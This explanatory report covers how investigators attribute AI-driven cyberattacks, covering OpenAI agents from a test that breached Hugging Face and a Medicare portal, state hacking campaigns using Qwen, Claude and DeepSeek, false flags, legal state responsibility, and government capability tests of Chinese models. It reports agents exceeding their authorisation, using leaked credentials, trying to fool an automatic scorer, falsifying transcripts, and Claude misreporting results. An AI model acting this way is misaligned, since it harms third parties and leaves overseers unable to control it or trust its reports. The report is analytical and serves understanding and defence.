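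Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, presents this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible. He worked from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI's report confirms the exchange, though it dates the company's first contact to 17 July and Willison dates it to 16 July. The report also gives the reply less weight, saying that the matching credentials only raised the possibility that both companies were looking at the same attack. The link grew stronger when Hugging Face said that its investigators had also found the third-party account and the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then judged that its agents were probably the attackers.

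That caution was reasonable, because only the hostname pointed to OpenAI itself. A credential is usually a long random string, so two investigators who hold the same one have almost certainly found traces of the same leak or theft. But the agents had picked up some Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset, where a different attacker could have found them too. OpenAI says an attacker had taken the matching credentials, which suggests that they came from inside Hugging Face, but it does not specify where the agents got them. The shared account was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents had entered it with a leaked password that others could have used.

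OpenAI also needed some luck to make the connection. The alert of 19 July was about attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and the company says those attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, the last action Hugging Face recovered was six days old. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, its staff might not have looked at the stored files for some time.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software store, and an investigation showed that agents had done it. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The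 agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says that a monitoring system it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Without that system, OpenAI did not recognise the attack as the work of its own agents when it read a public description of it and spoke to Hugging Face.

### Activity in May that the first accounts missed

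Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, but OpenAI's August report describes agents using the site two months earlier. On 13 May an agent that needed a missing file for a training task searched Hugging Face for it, using an access token that one of the site's users had accidentally exposed. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed tokens. They used some of these tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there. Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk covers other events in May but not these.

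OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion, and says it happened during unrelated research. The May activity therefore doesn't undermine the identification of the July agents, but a complete search should have covered it too. Because the agents in May had real users' tokens, Hugging Face's records would have attributed their actions to those users. A search for signs of the July break-in could easily have missed the May activity.

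The May visits would still have helped an investigator who had found them. The agent of 13 May searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there, and the July agents reasoned similarly. Two similar visits, two months apart, would have suggested that somebody's agents kept coming to Hugging Face for help with tests. OpenAI had a better chance of noticing this, since one of its internal teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access around 26 May. The company now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

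### Would anyone have known without OpenAI?

The public learned who attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had recorded thousands of actions, worked with outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but five days after it announced the intrusion, nobody had publicly named a culprit.

But Hugging Face's own findings already included an OpenAI hostname. OpenAI's report does not include when Hugging Face noticed the hostname or how the company interpreted it. The internal server name may have meant nothing to Hugging Face, or the company may have recognised it and taken OpenAI for another victim. The trail also ran through a third-party account and a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and both owners were innocent. A hostname shows that traffic passed through a system but not who directed it. The hostname may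 also have contributed to Delangue's suspicion of a frontier lab, in which case his company was closer to identifying the source of the attack than its announcement suggested.

Law enforcement could have continued from there. Modal and the company with the storage account would normally have connection records. American investigators could have required OpenAI to produce its own, along with the test logs that would have shown the agents were OpenAI's. Someone would therefore probably have identified OpenAI eventually without a voluntary disclosure, though perhaps only after weeks or months. If the operator had been in a country that refused to cooperate, investigators might have been unable to compel it to produce records and got no further than the hostname.

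The exact models would have been much harder to identify without OpenAI's records, and even the company's own description changed. On 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it called the unreleased model "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it described the model as a research prototype of comparable size that it had never intended to release. An unnamed source quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* counted three models, including one that had not gone through some of the usual training. OpenAI counts two in its report. The source may have included a different unreleased model that, according to the report, attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

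Only the operator's records could show what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood, who read agents' private reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations are similar, and Hugging Face could not have distinguished them from outside. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 27 July Hugging Face was still asking OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

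The same records are the main evidence that no person ordered the attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the agents had acted alone "as far as we can tell". In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that this framing protects OpenAI, because people chose to switch off the safeguards and told the models to look for complex ways to attack. Both can be right, because OpenAI's staff set up the test and were responsible for containing it, but identifying them as the operators does not establish that any of them intended to attack Hugging Face.

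Outsiders have partly checked OpenAI's account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at its offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Even an operator's logs therefore need checking against other evidence, although OpenAI says the logs its own graders and monitors see were unaffected.

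METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so the account of how OpenAI found out rests on the company's own word. That account is still fairly credible. Hugging Face took part in the exchange of 20 July and would know if OpenAI had misreported it. OpenAI also had little to gain by falsely claiming responsibility for a break-in. It had more reason to play down the extent of the break-in, and the first accounts of that were incomplete. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time that the two companies described materially different routes into the systems. OpenAI's August report includes elements of both.

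### What a government might have concluded

For most of July, a government following the case would have had to assess it without OpenAI's records. Analysts usually suspect criminals or foreign intelligence services of a sophisticated intrusion. An attacker who ignores saleable data and reads cybersecurity datasets does not look like a criminal, so an analyst considering only those two explanations would strongly suspect a state.

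The table uses invented numbers to show how strongly. The second column gives the probability the analyst first assigns to each kind of attacker, and the third gives the chance that such an attacker would behave as this one did. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the fourth column. The last column repeats the calculation for an analyst who never considers a test that got out of control.

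| Explanation | Initial belief | Chance of this behaviour | Updated belief | Updated belief without the third explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 65% | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Foreign state | 30% | 10% | 39% | 82% |
| Company's test out of control | 5% | 80% | 52% | – |

Both analysts have the same evidence and reason correctly from it, but the second is 82% confident in the wrong answer. A fingerprint search fails the same way when the right model is missing from the list of candidates. Few analysts would have included the third explanation before July 2026, since OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

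Hugging Face's suggestion that the model might be open-weight could have led hurried readers to suspect China, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, although anyone in any country can run them. Schneier thinks that if the attack had come from a Chinese company's model, it would have caused an international crisis. In fact, the attacker and the victim were both American companies, and Delangue said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he believed there had been no malicious intent.

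In a second case, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected its agents to that intrusion, nine days after they first took data from the company's live systems. The Medicare report came 72 to 101 days after the entry, depending on the day in June, and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

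If Australian officials had noticed the entry in June, they would have had good reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, because health records are useful for both espionage and extortion. Tracing it to American servers would have done little to change that suspicion, since attackers often rent or hijack machines in other countries. The officials might have warned allies about a hostile state or spent months searching for a data thief who did not exist. If they had noticed nothing, they would have depended entirely on OpenAI to tell them about it.

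From 21 July the officials would have had a precedent, and they could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had been in the portal. But the company did not find out until August, so an honest answer in late July would have been a false denial. Such a mistake would be more dangerous between rivals than between Australia and an American company. A government that receives a denial should therefore ask which records the operator searched and what dates they cover, whether the denial comes from a company or through a diplomatic line such as the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

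## State cyber operations that use another country's model

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the company that developed the models also ran them. Government hackers often use a model that someone else developed, sometimes in a country uninvolved in the attack, so an investigator can identify the model correctly and still not know who attacked.

### LAMEHUG: a Russian group and a Chinese model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) received reports of emails to government authorities from someone posing as a ministry official. The emails carried malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The team published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

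The LAMEHUG malware sent requests over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and acted on the answers. The model was running on Hugging Face, an American platform. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA attributed the malware with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence.

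The model was probably easier to identify than the attacker. A program that calls a model on Hugging Face normally has to name it, so anyone who can read the program can identify the model. Nothing about Qwen connects it with APT28, so CERT-UA must have had other grounds for the attribution. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that CERT-UA did not give them. American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated to rate higher, and CERT-UA may have meant something similar.

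Google reported the same malware in November 2025 under the name PROMPTSTEAL and also attributed it to APT28. This supports CERT-UA's attribution because Google has its own data on attacks against its customers, although it published after CERT-UA and knew of its conclusion. The description in MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used security reference catalogue, names APT28 without stating a level of confidence. Google's finding may justify some of that added certainty, but the description does not mention CERT-UA's doubts.

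### GTG-1002: what Anthropic could see

In mid-September 2025, the American company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

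Claude is not open-weight, so its users have to send their requests to a provider that can log them. Anthropic could read the prompts, which contained the targets and the operators' cover story that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic could also see that, at its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person can work. From this and other patterns of activity, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work without human direction.

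These records are good evidence of automation and of the operators' aims, but not of their nationality. A criminal gang with the same software would have produced the same request rates, and several countries' intelligence services might have chosen similar targets. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, which suggests a larger organisation but doesn't identify it. Account details such as payments and internet addresses might have shown more, as Anthropic says they did in the distillation cases, but it published none for GTG-1002.

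In addition, the company could see only what the group did with Claude. Claude's reports of its own results were also unreliable, because it sometimes listed passwords as working when they did not. A provider that relied on the transcripts alone would have overestimated the damage.

In its public announcement, Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report states this as fact without giving reasons. It also names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own logs. Withholding all this can be justified, because details help attackers avoid detection next time and victims often want privacy. But as in the distillation cases, outsiders can't check the attribution and have to allow for Anthropic's interest in restricting chip exports.

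Much of the published criticism concerned how much the campaign mattered rather than who ran it. Just Security reports that some outside researchers questioned its effectiveness because Claude had made up data and passwords. According to Lawfare, others argued that defenders should be able to detect the group's open-source tools fairly easily. Lawfare responds that the innovation was the framework connecting the tools to the model, regardless of which tools or model the group chose. That is a reasonable answer about the campaign's importance, but it does not help verify who ran it.

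Later evidence that Chinese hackers use Claude makes Anthropic's account more plausible. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators, whom the researchers describe as Chinese, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, together with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. But nothing published links these servers to GTG-1002. The operators' logs covered both models, whereas Anthropic's records would have covered only Claude.

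Separate reports of a cyber operation can draw on the same evidence. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* covers an October 2026 report by the security company TrendAI on a Russian-linked campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. TrendAI took the case from Anthropic, which is the only known observer of the campaign. Similarly, The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that the software company ConnectWise announced in October 2026 that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to have attacked it. ConnectWise said its evidence included intelligence from Microsoft, which had made the same attribution.

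### Models that nobody is watching

LAMEHUG used Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face, which could have kept records of that use. If the attackers had run Qwen themselves, no outside company would have had those records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, describes China's capable open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight".

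Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers installing open models on cloud networks they had broken into. This hid the hackers from the commercial services that might have monitored them. A victim who found such a model could use its weights to identify exactly which model it was, but not who had installed it.

More often the model stays on the attacker's server and the victim sees only its effects. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, studied a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The software on the victims' machines contained no AI and only carried out commands. The victims' logs recorded familiar kinds of activity, but at a faster pace. Speed can indicate that software is directing an attack, but in February the American think tank CNAS (2026) warned that the US government had no systematic way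 to tell whether an attack had used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

Investigators have had to leave some models unnamed. In July 2026, a system of up to eight agents broke into Taiwanese government networks over four days. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm Dream investigated but could not determine the model, and that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source. In October, a Chinese-linked group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the group's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike had recovered transcripts of the operation and still named the group, so investigators can attribute an attack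 to a group without identifying every model it used.

Even the attackers may be wrong about which model they are using. Google found in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, was passing requests to jailbroken commercial models.

Lee argues that Chinese models make attacks harder to trace because the companies behind them do not report criminal use, while Anthropic and OpenAI do. Misuse of Claude may become public because Anthropic looks for it and publishes what it finds, whereas misuse of DeepSeek tends to become public only when a victim or a security firm finds the attackers' files. This difference also distorts any count of which models hackers prefer, because American models will be over-represented in providers' reports by an unknown amount.

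### How investigators attribute an attack

Investigators attribute an attack to a state by combining technical evidence, such as code and servers, with operational evidence, such as working hours, language and choice of targets. They then weigh the political context, including which government would want the stolen information. Governments may also have intercepted messages or human sources that they never disclose. Whether to accuse another state publicly is a separate, political decision.

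The breaches of several US government systems in late 2026 show how the importance of these kinds of evidence can change. The attackers used ARTEX, a harness that lets agents carry out most of an attack by themselves, which a Chinese engineer had released in July as a tool for testing defences. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reported that two people familiar with the breach told The New York Times in November that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China.

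The use of ARTEX was a weak reason to suspect China. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it, and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) identifies two of them as North Korean. Microsoft also saw criminals using it. A Chinese company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November, but Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. By that month, more than 130 variants were in circulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The use of ARTEX also does not show which model the attackers used, because the tool can work with any model, according to Microsoft.

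By 4 December the case against China had better support. LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report, says that American specialists relied on when the hackers were active and the kinds of networks they chose. Officials were "quite confident" about China's role in breaching an unclassified analysis system that the CIA uses and called its role in the other breaches likely, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* quotes the Chinese embassy, which said that China opposes hacking and accused others of using the issue to smear it. The FBI declined to comment, and President Trump played the matter down, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like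 FBI and CIA, using AI*. The attribution came from unnamed officials, with no published evidence that outsiders could check.

AI also weakens the traditional method of grouping attacks by shared code, which assumes that writing new malware is slow and that hackers reuse what they have. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a single espionage group that used AI to expand its arsenal and had created seven families of malware. If each operation can have new code, investigators will have to rely more on how the operators behave.

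Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, advises defenders to worry less about which model an attacker is using and more about the speed that AI adds. This is sensible advice for stopping an attack, but the model's name can still help investigators find the attacker afterwards by leading them to a company with records. The name is more useful if the model is Claude, which gives them a provider to ask, than if it is Qwen, which may lead to any of several hosts or to none.

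### Could a model be a false flag?

A *false flag* is an operation designed to make someone else look responsible. Open-weight models seem to make one easy, and the argument against trusting a model as evidence runs as follows:

1. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge.
2. Attackers from other countries have reasons to do this, and one possible reason is to look Chinese.
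3. A Chinese model is therefore about as likely to appear in another country's attack as in a Chinese one.
4. So finding a Chinese model is almost no evidence of a Chinese attacker.

The weights are freely available, and hackers have other reasons to choose a Chinese model, most of which have nothing to do with deception. An analyst at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, whom Lee quotes, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", which would appeal to a hacker anywhere. In the LAMEHUG case, suspected Russian hackers used a Chinese model and made no obvious effort to look Chinese.

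The use of a Chinese model is weak evidence that the attacker is Chinese. Chinese operations are more likely than others to use one, because Chinese hackers can't officially buy Claude and may prefer models that handle Chinese well. Suppose that 60% of Chinese operations and 30% of other countries' operations use a Chinese model. An investigator who was 40% sure that the attacker was Chinese should become 57% sure after finding a Chinese model. A clue that was 20 times as likely in a Chinese operation as in another country's would raise the same 40% to 93%.

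A convincing false flag would have to fit the rest of the evidence. The table lists clues from the 2026 cases and what an impostor would need to fake each one.

| Clue | Where investigators found it | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | Vapor Panda | A download |
| Chinese-made attack tool | US agencies, Kaspersky's case | A download |
| Comments or instructions in Chinese | Vapor Panda, Kaspersky's case | A Chinese speaker, or a model that writes Chinese |
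| Activity in Chinese office hours | US agencies, Kaspersky's case | A timetable, kept up throughout the campaign |
| Targets that interest China | US agencies | Time and effort spent on China's priorities |
| Data from earlier thefts | Vapor Panda | The same stolen data |

The clues near the top of the table are very easy to fake, and AI has made the language clue even easier. Working hours are harder to fake for weeks without a slip, but agents can run at any time, so the hours are most useful as evidence when they reflect human decisions. They also give only a rough location. Kaspersky noticed that the operators mostly restarted their server during business hours in a time zone that covers China but also Taiwan, Singapore, Perth and the Russian city of Irkutsk. Kaspersky named no group but concluded that the operator probably spoke Chinese.

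The last two clues are harder to fake. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agent a directory copied from the victim's mail server in 2022 and a key that the operator said came from a May 2024 leak. An impostor would have needed to steal or buy the same material. Stolen data does get sold and shared, so even this evidence is not conclusive.

Investigators can go wrong by treating easily faked clues as independent. If a Chinese model, a Chinese tool and Chinese comments each doubled the odds that an operation was Chinese, an investigator who started at 40% would reach 84%. But someone impersonating a Chinese group would fake all three, so together they are little better than one clue at ruling out impersonation.

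Past false flags have failed because one trace did not fit the others. In 2018, malware that disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea carried a marker matching earlier North Korean code. Kaspersky showed that the marker did not match the rest of the program and must have been forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A model chosen as a decoy would be harder to expose because the attacker really would be using it. Investigators would find a genuine Chinese model, and their only mistake would be to conclude from it that China was behind the attack.

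### When a state is legally responsible

Security companies describe hacking groups as "state-sponsored", "state-aligned" or having a "China nexus", but none of these terms is a legal category. The usual legal standard comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law.

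Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state. If APT28 is a unit of Russian military intelligence and sent LAMEHUG, Russia is responsible for sending it, and Ukraine does not have to prove that anyone in Moscow gave the order. Article 8 covers people outside the government, whose conduct counts if they are in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state when they carry it out. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping a group was not enough to make a state responsible for the group's conduct, and that the state must have had effective control of the operations in question.

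This standard is hard to meet because many hackers work for companies. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. Lee writes that the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. A list of clients is good evidence of a relationship, but it does not show that either client ordered or controlled a particular break-in, as a contract or instructions for that operation would.

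The model's country of origin is irrelevant to this test. China is not responsible for an attack on Ukraine merely because a Chinese company published the weights the attacker used. It could share responsibility under Article 16 if the Chinese state itself knowingly helped Russia commit a wrongful act, but releasing a model to the public is not that kind of help.

The law is harder to apply when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The articles were written with people in mind, and an agent is not a legal person, so the natural approach is to treat it as a tool and ask who was using it. If a military unit launches an agent that attacks a hospital without being told to, the state will find it hard to escape responsibility. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Lawyers could argue about whether that rule covers software,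 but the unit that launched the agent is an organ of the state either way.

The outcome is much less certain with a contractor. Suppose a ministry hires a company to copy files from a telecommunications firm, and the company's agent breaks into a hospital to look for passwords. Neither the ministry nor the company chose the hospital. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, the question is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The victim's government would say that looking for passwords was part of the job. The ministry would reply that it had ordered an operation against one company only, and might add that it could not have had effective control over a decision a machine made in seconds.

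Most of the evidence to settle such a dispute would be in the operator's logs. In the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike's recovered transcripts show a person stepping in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The transcripts could help prove that the operator controlled the agents, but they would not prove that a ministry controlled the operator, as Article 8 requires.

Responsibility also requires a breach of international law, and governments disagree about whether espionage alone breaches it. If there has been a breach, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. But if a government takes countermeasures against China because the attack used a Chinese model, and the attacker was someone else, that government has itself committed a wrongful act against China.

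## Assessing foreign models: ChatBIT, the V2U drone and US tests of Chinese systems

Governments also want to know how good another country's AI is, whoever is using it. They can read what its researchers publish, take apart equipment captured from its forces, or test its models themselves. A paper may name the model a system was built from without saying whether anyone uses the system. Captured equipment proves that a system is in use. Testing measures a model's ability, but governments can only test models they can obtain.

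### ChatBIT: what a paper gave away

In November 2024 Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a Chinese academic paper from that June about ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Its six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They built ChatBIT by further training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

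The paper is good evidence of ChatBIT's origin because the developers named the base model themselves, and a Chinese military laboratory had no obvious reason to falsely claim to have used a model from Meta, an American company whose terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised. ChatBIT's weights were not public, so outsiders could not confirm the claim by testing whether it was derived from Meta's model.

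The evidence of capability was much weaker. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They used only about 100,000 military dialogues for the further training, and did not say whether the tool had entered service. The Pentagon told Reuters that it was monitoring competitors' AI capabilities, but neither confirmed nor denied that anyone was using ChatBIT.

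Procurement records come closer to showing use, because armies don't usually pay for tools they don't plan to use. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a later review of Chinese papers, patents and tenders, which found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year referred to DeepSeek's models and one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. ChatBIT had therefore become a poor guide to what the PLA was likely to run. But a tender shows only what a buyer wanted. An award notice would show that someone had won the contract, and delivery or maintenance records would be needed to show that the system worked and that soldiers were using it. Secret contracts would not appear in public records. In its 2026 report *Red Lines*, CNAS judged that China's leading models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their power consumption and slow responses had prevented wide military deployment.

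### The V2U: what captured hardware can add

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published its examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. HUR found that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 fitted with a Jetson Orin module, a small Nvidia processor made for running neural networks in robots and cameras. HUR also said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

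HUR inferred part of what the V2U's software did from the drone's parts list. The drone had only one satellite-navigation module, although Ukraine jams such signals heavily, so HUR thought it might navigate by comparing its camera's view with images of the terrain stored on board. The inference is sensible, but a single module is also cheaper than several, so the parts alone don't prove it.

The parts limit how large the model can be. The biggest module in the Jetson Orin range has 64 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion weights at one byte each. The battery and the need to process images in flight would make the practical limit much lower. The parts do not identify the model's developer, because Nvidia's modules are on sale in many countries, and HUR did not name a model in its public account.

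Ukraine would learn far more by recovering the weights. A drone that has to keep working when its radio link fails must carry its model on board, so the weights should be in its storage. An analyst who extracted them could run the model on the same type of module, show it thousands of pictures of vehicles in different light and weather, and record which ones it marked as targets. These tests would reveal more than watching the drone in flight. Having the weights (white-box access) would also let the analyst calculate how each small change to a picture would alter the model's output, and use that to design camouflage or decoys. Comparing the weights with those of public image-recognition models might reveal the base model.

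A radio intercept allows none of this. It may reveal commands, video or position reports if the listener can decrypt them, but only from situations that actually occurred. A drone that chooses its target on board also does not need to transmit anything about the choice.

Captured weights may be encrypted or damaged, and the next batch of drones may carry a different version. The weights also don't contain the rules that the surrounding software imposes, such as whether a person must approve a target before the drone dives. An analyst would need to recover that software too before concluding that the drone attacks without human approval.

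### American tests of Chinese models

Anyone who can download or query a foreign model can test it directly. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025. In November it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

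The last full evaluation before the autumn of 2026 was CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. These are some of its results, in percent:

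| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
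| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |

The gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics, but only by margins that chance could explain, and both models were close to the maximum score. In programming, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which is CAISI's own test and has never been published. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which probably explains part of the difference between the two leads. PortBench may also be harder.

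To combine such results, CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sit different questions. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

In CAISI's spring evaluation (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point advantage on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

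The tester measures a model's lag by finding when the best American models reached the same level of ability. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months by release date. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

CAISI's latest test, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only cyber skills. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the two bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and its hardest goal is to run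 any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never reached that goal, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

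### Why the estimates of the lag differ

In 2026, several groups estimated the lag at between four and eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put it at four to seven months. The other new figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
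| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and the best American models | Several fields | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight model and best closed model | Many published tests | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models | Cyber only | 6–7 months |

Some of these differences exist because CAISI compares countries, while AISI and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but some Chinese models are closed, including some of Alibaba's best Qwen models.

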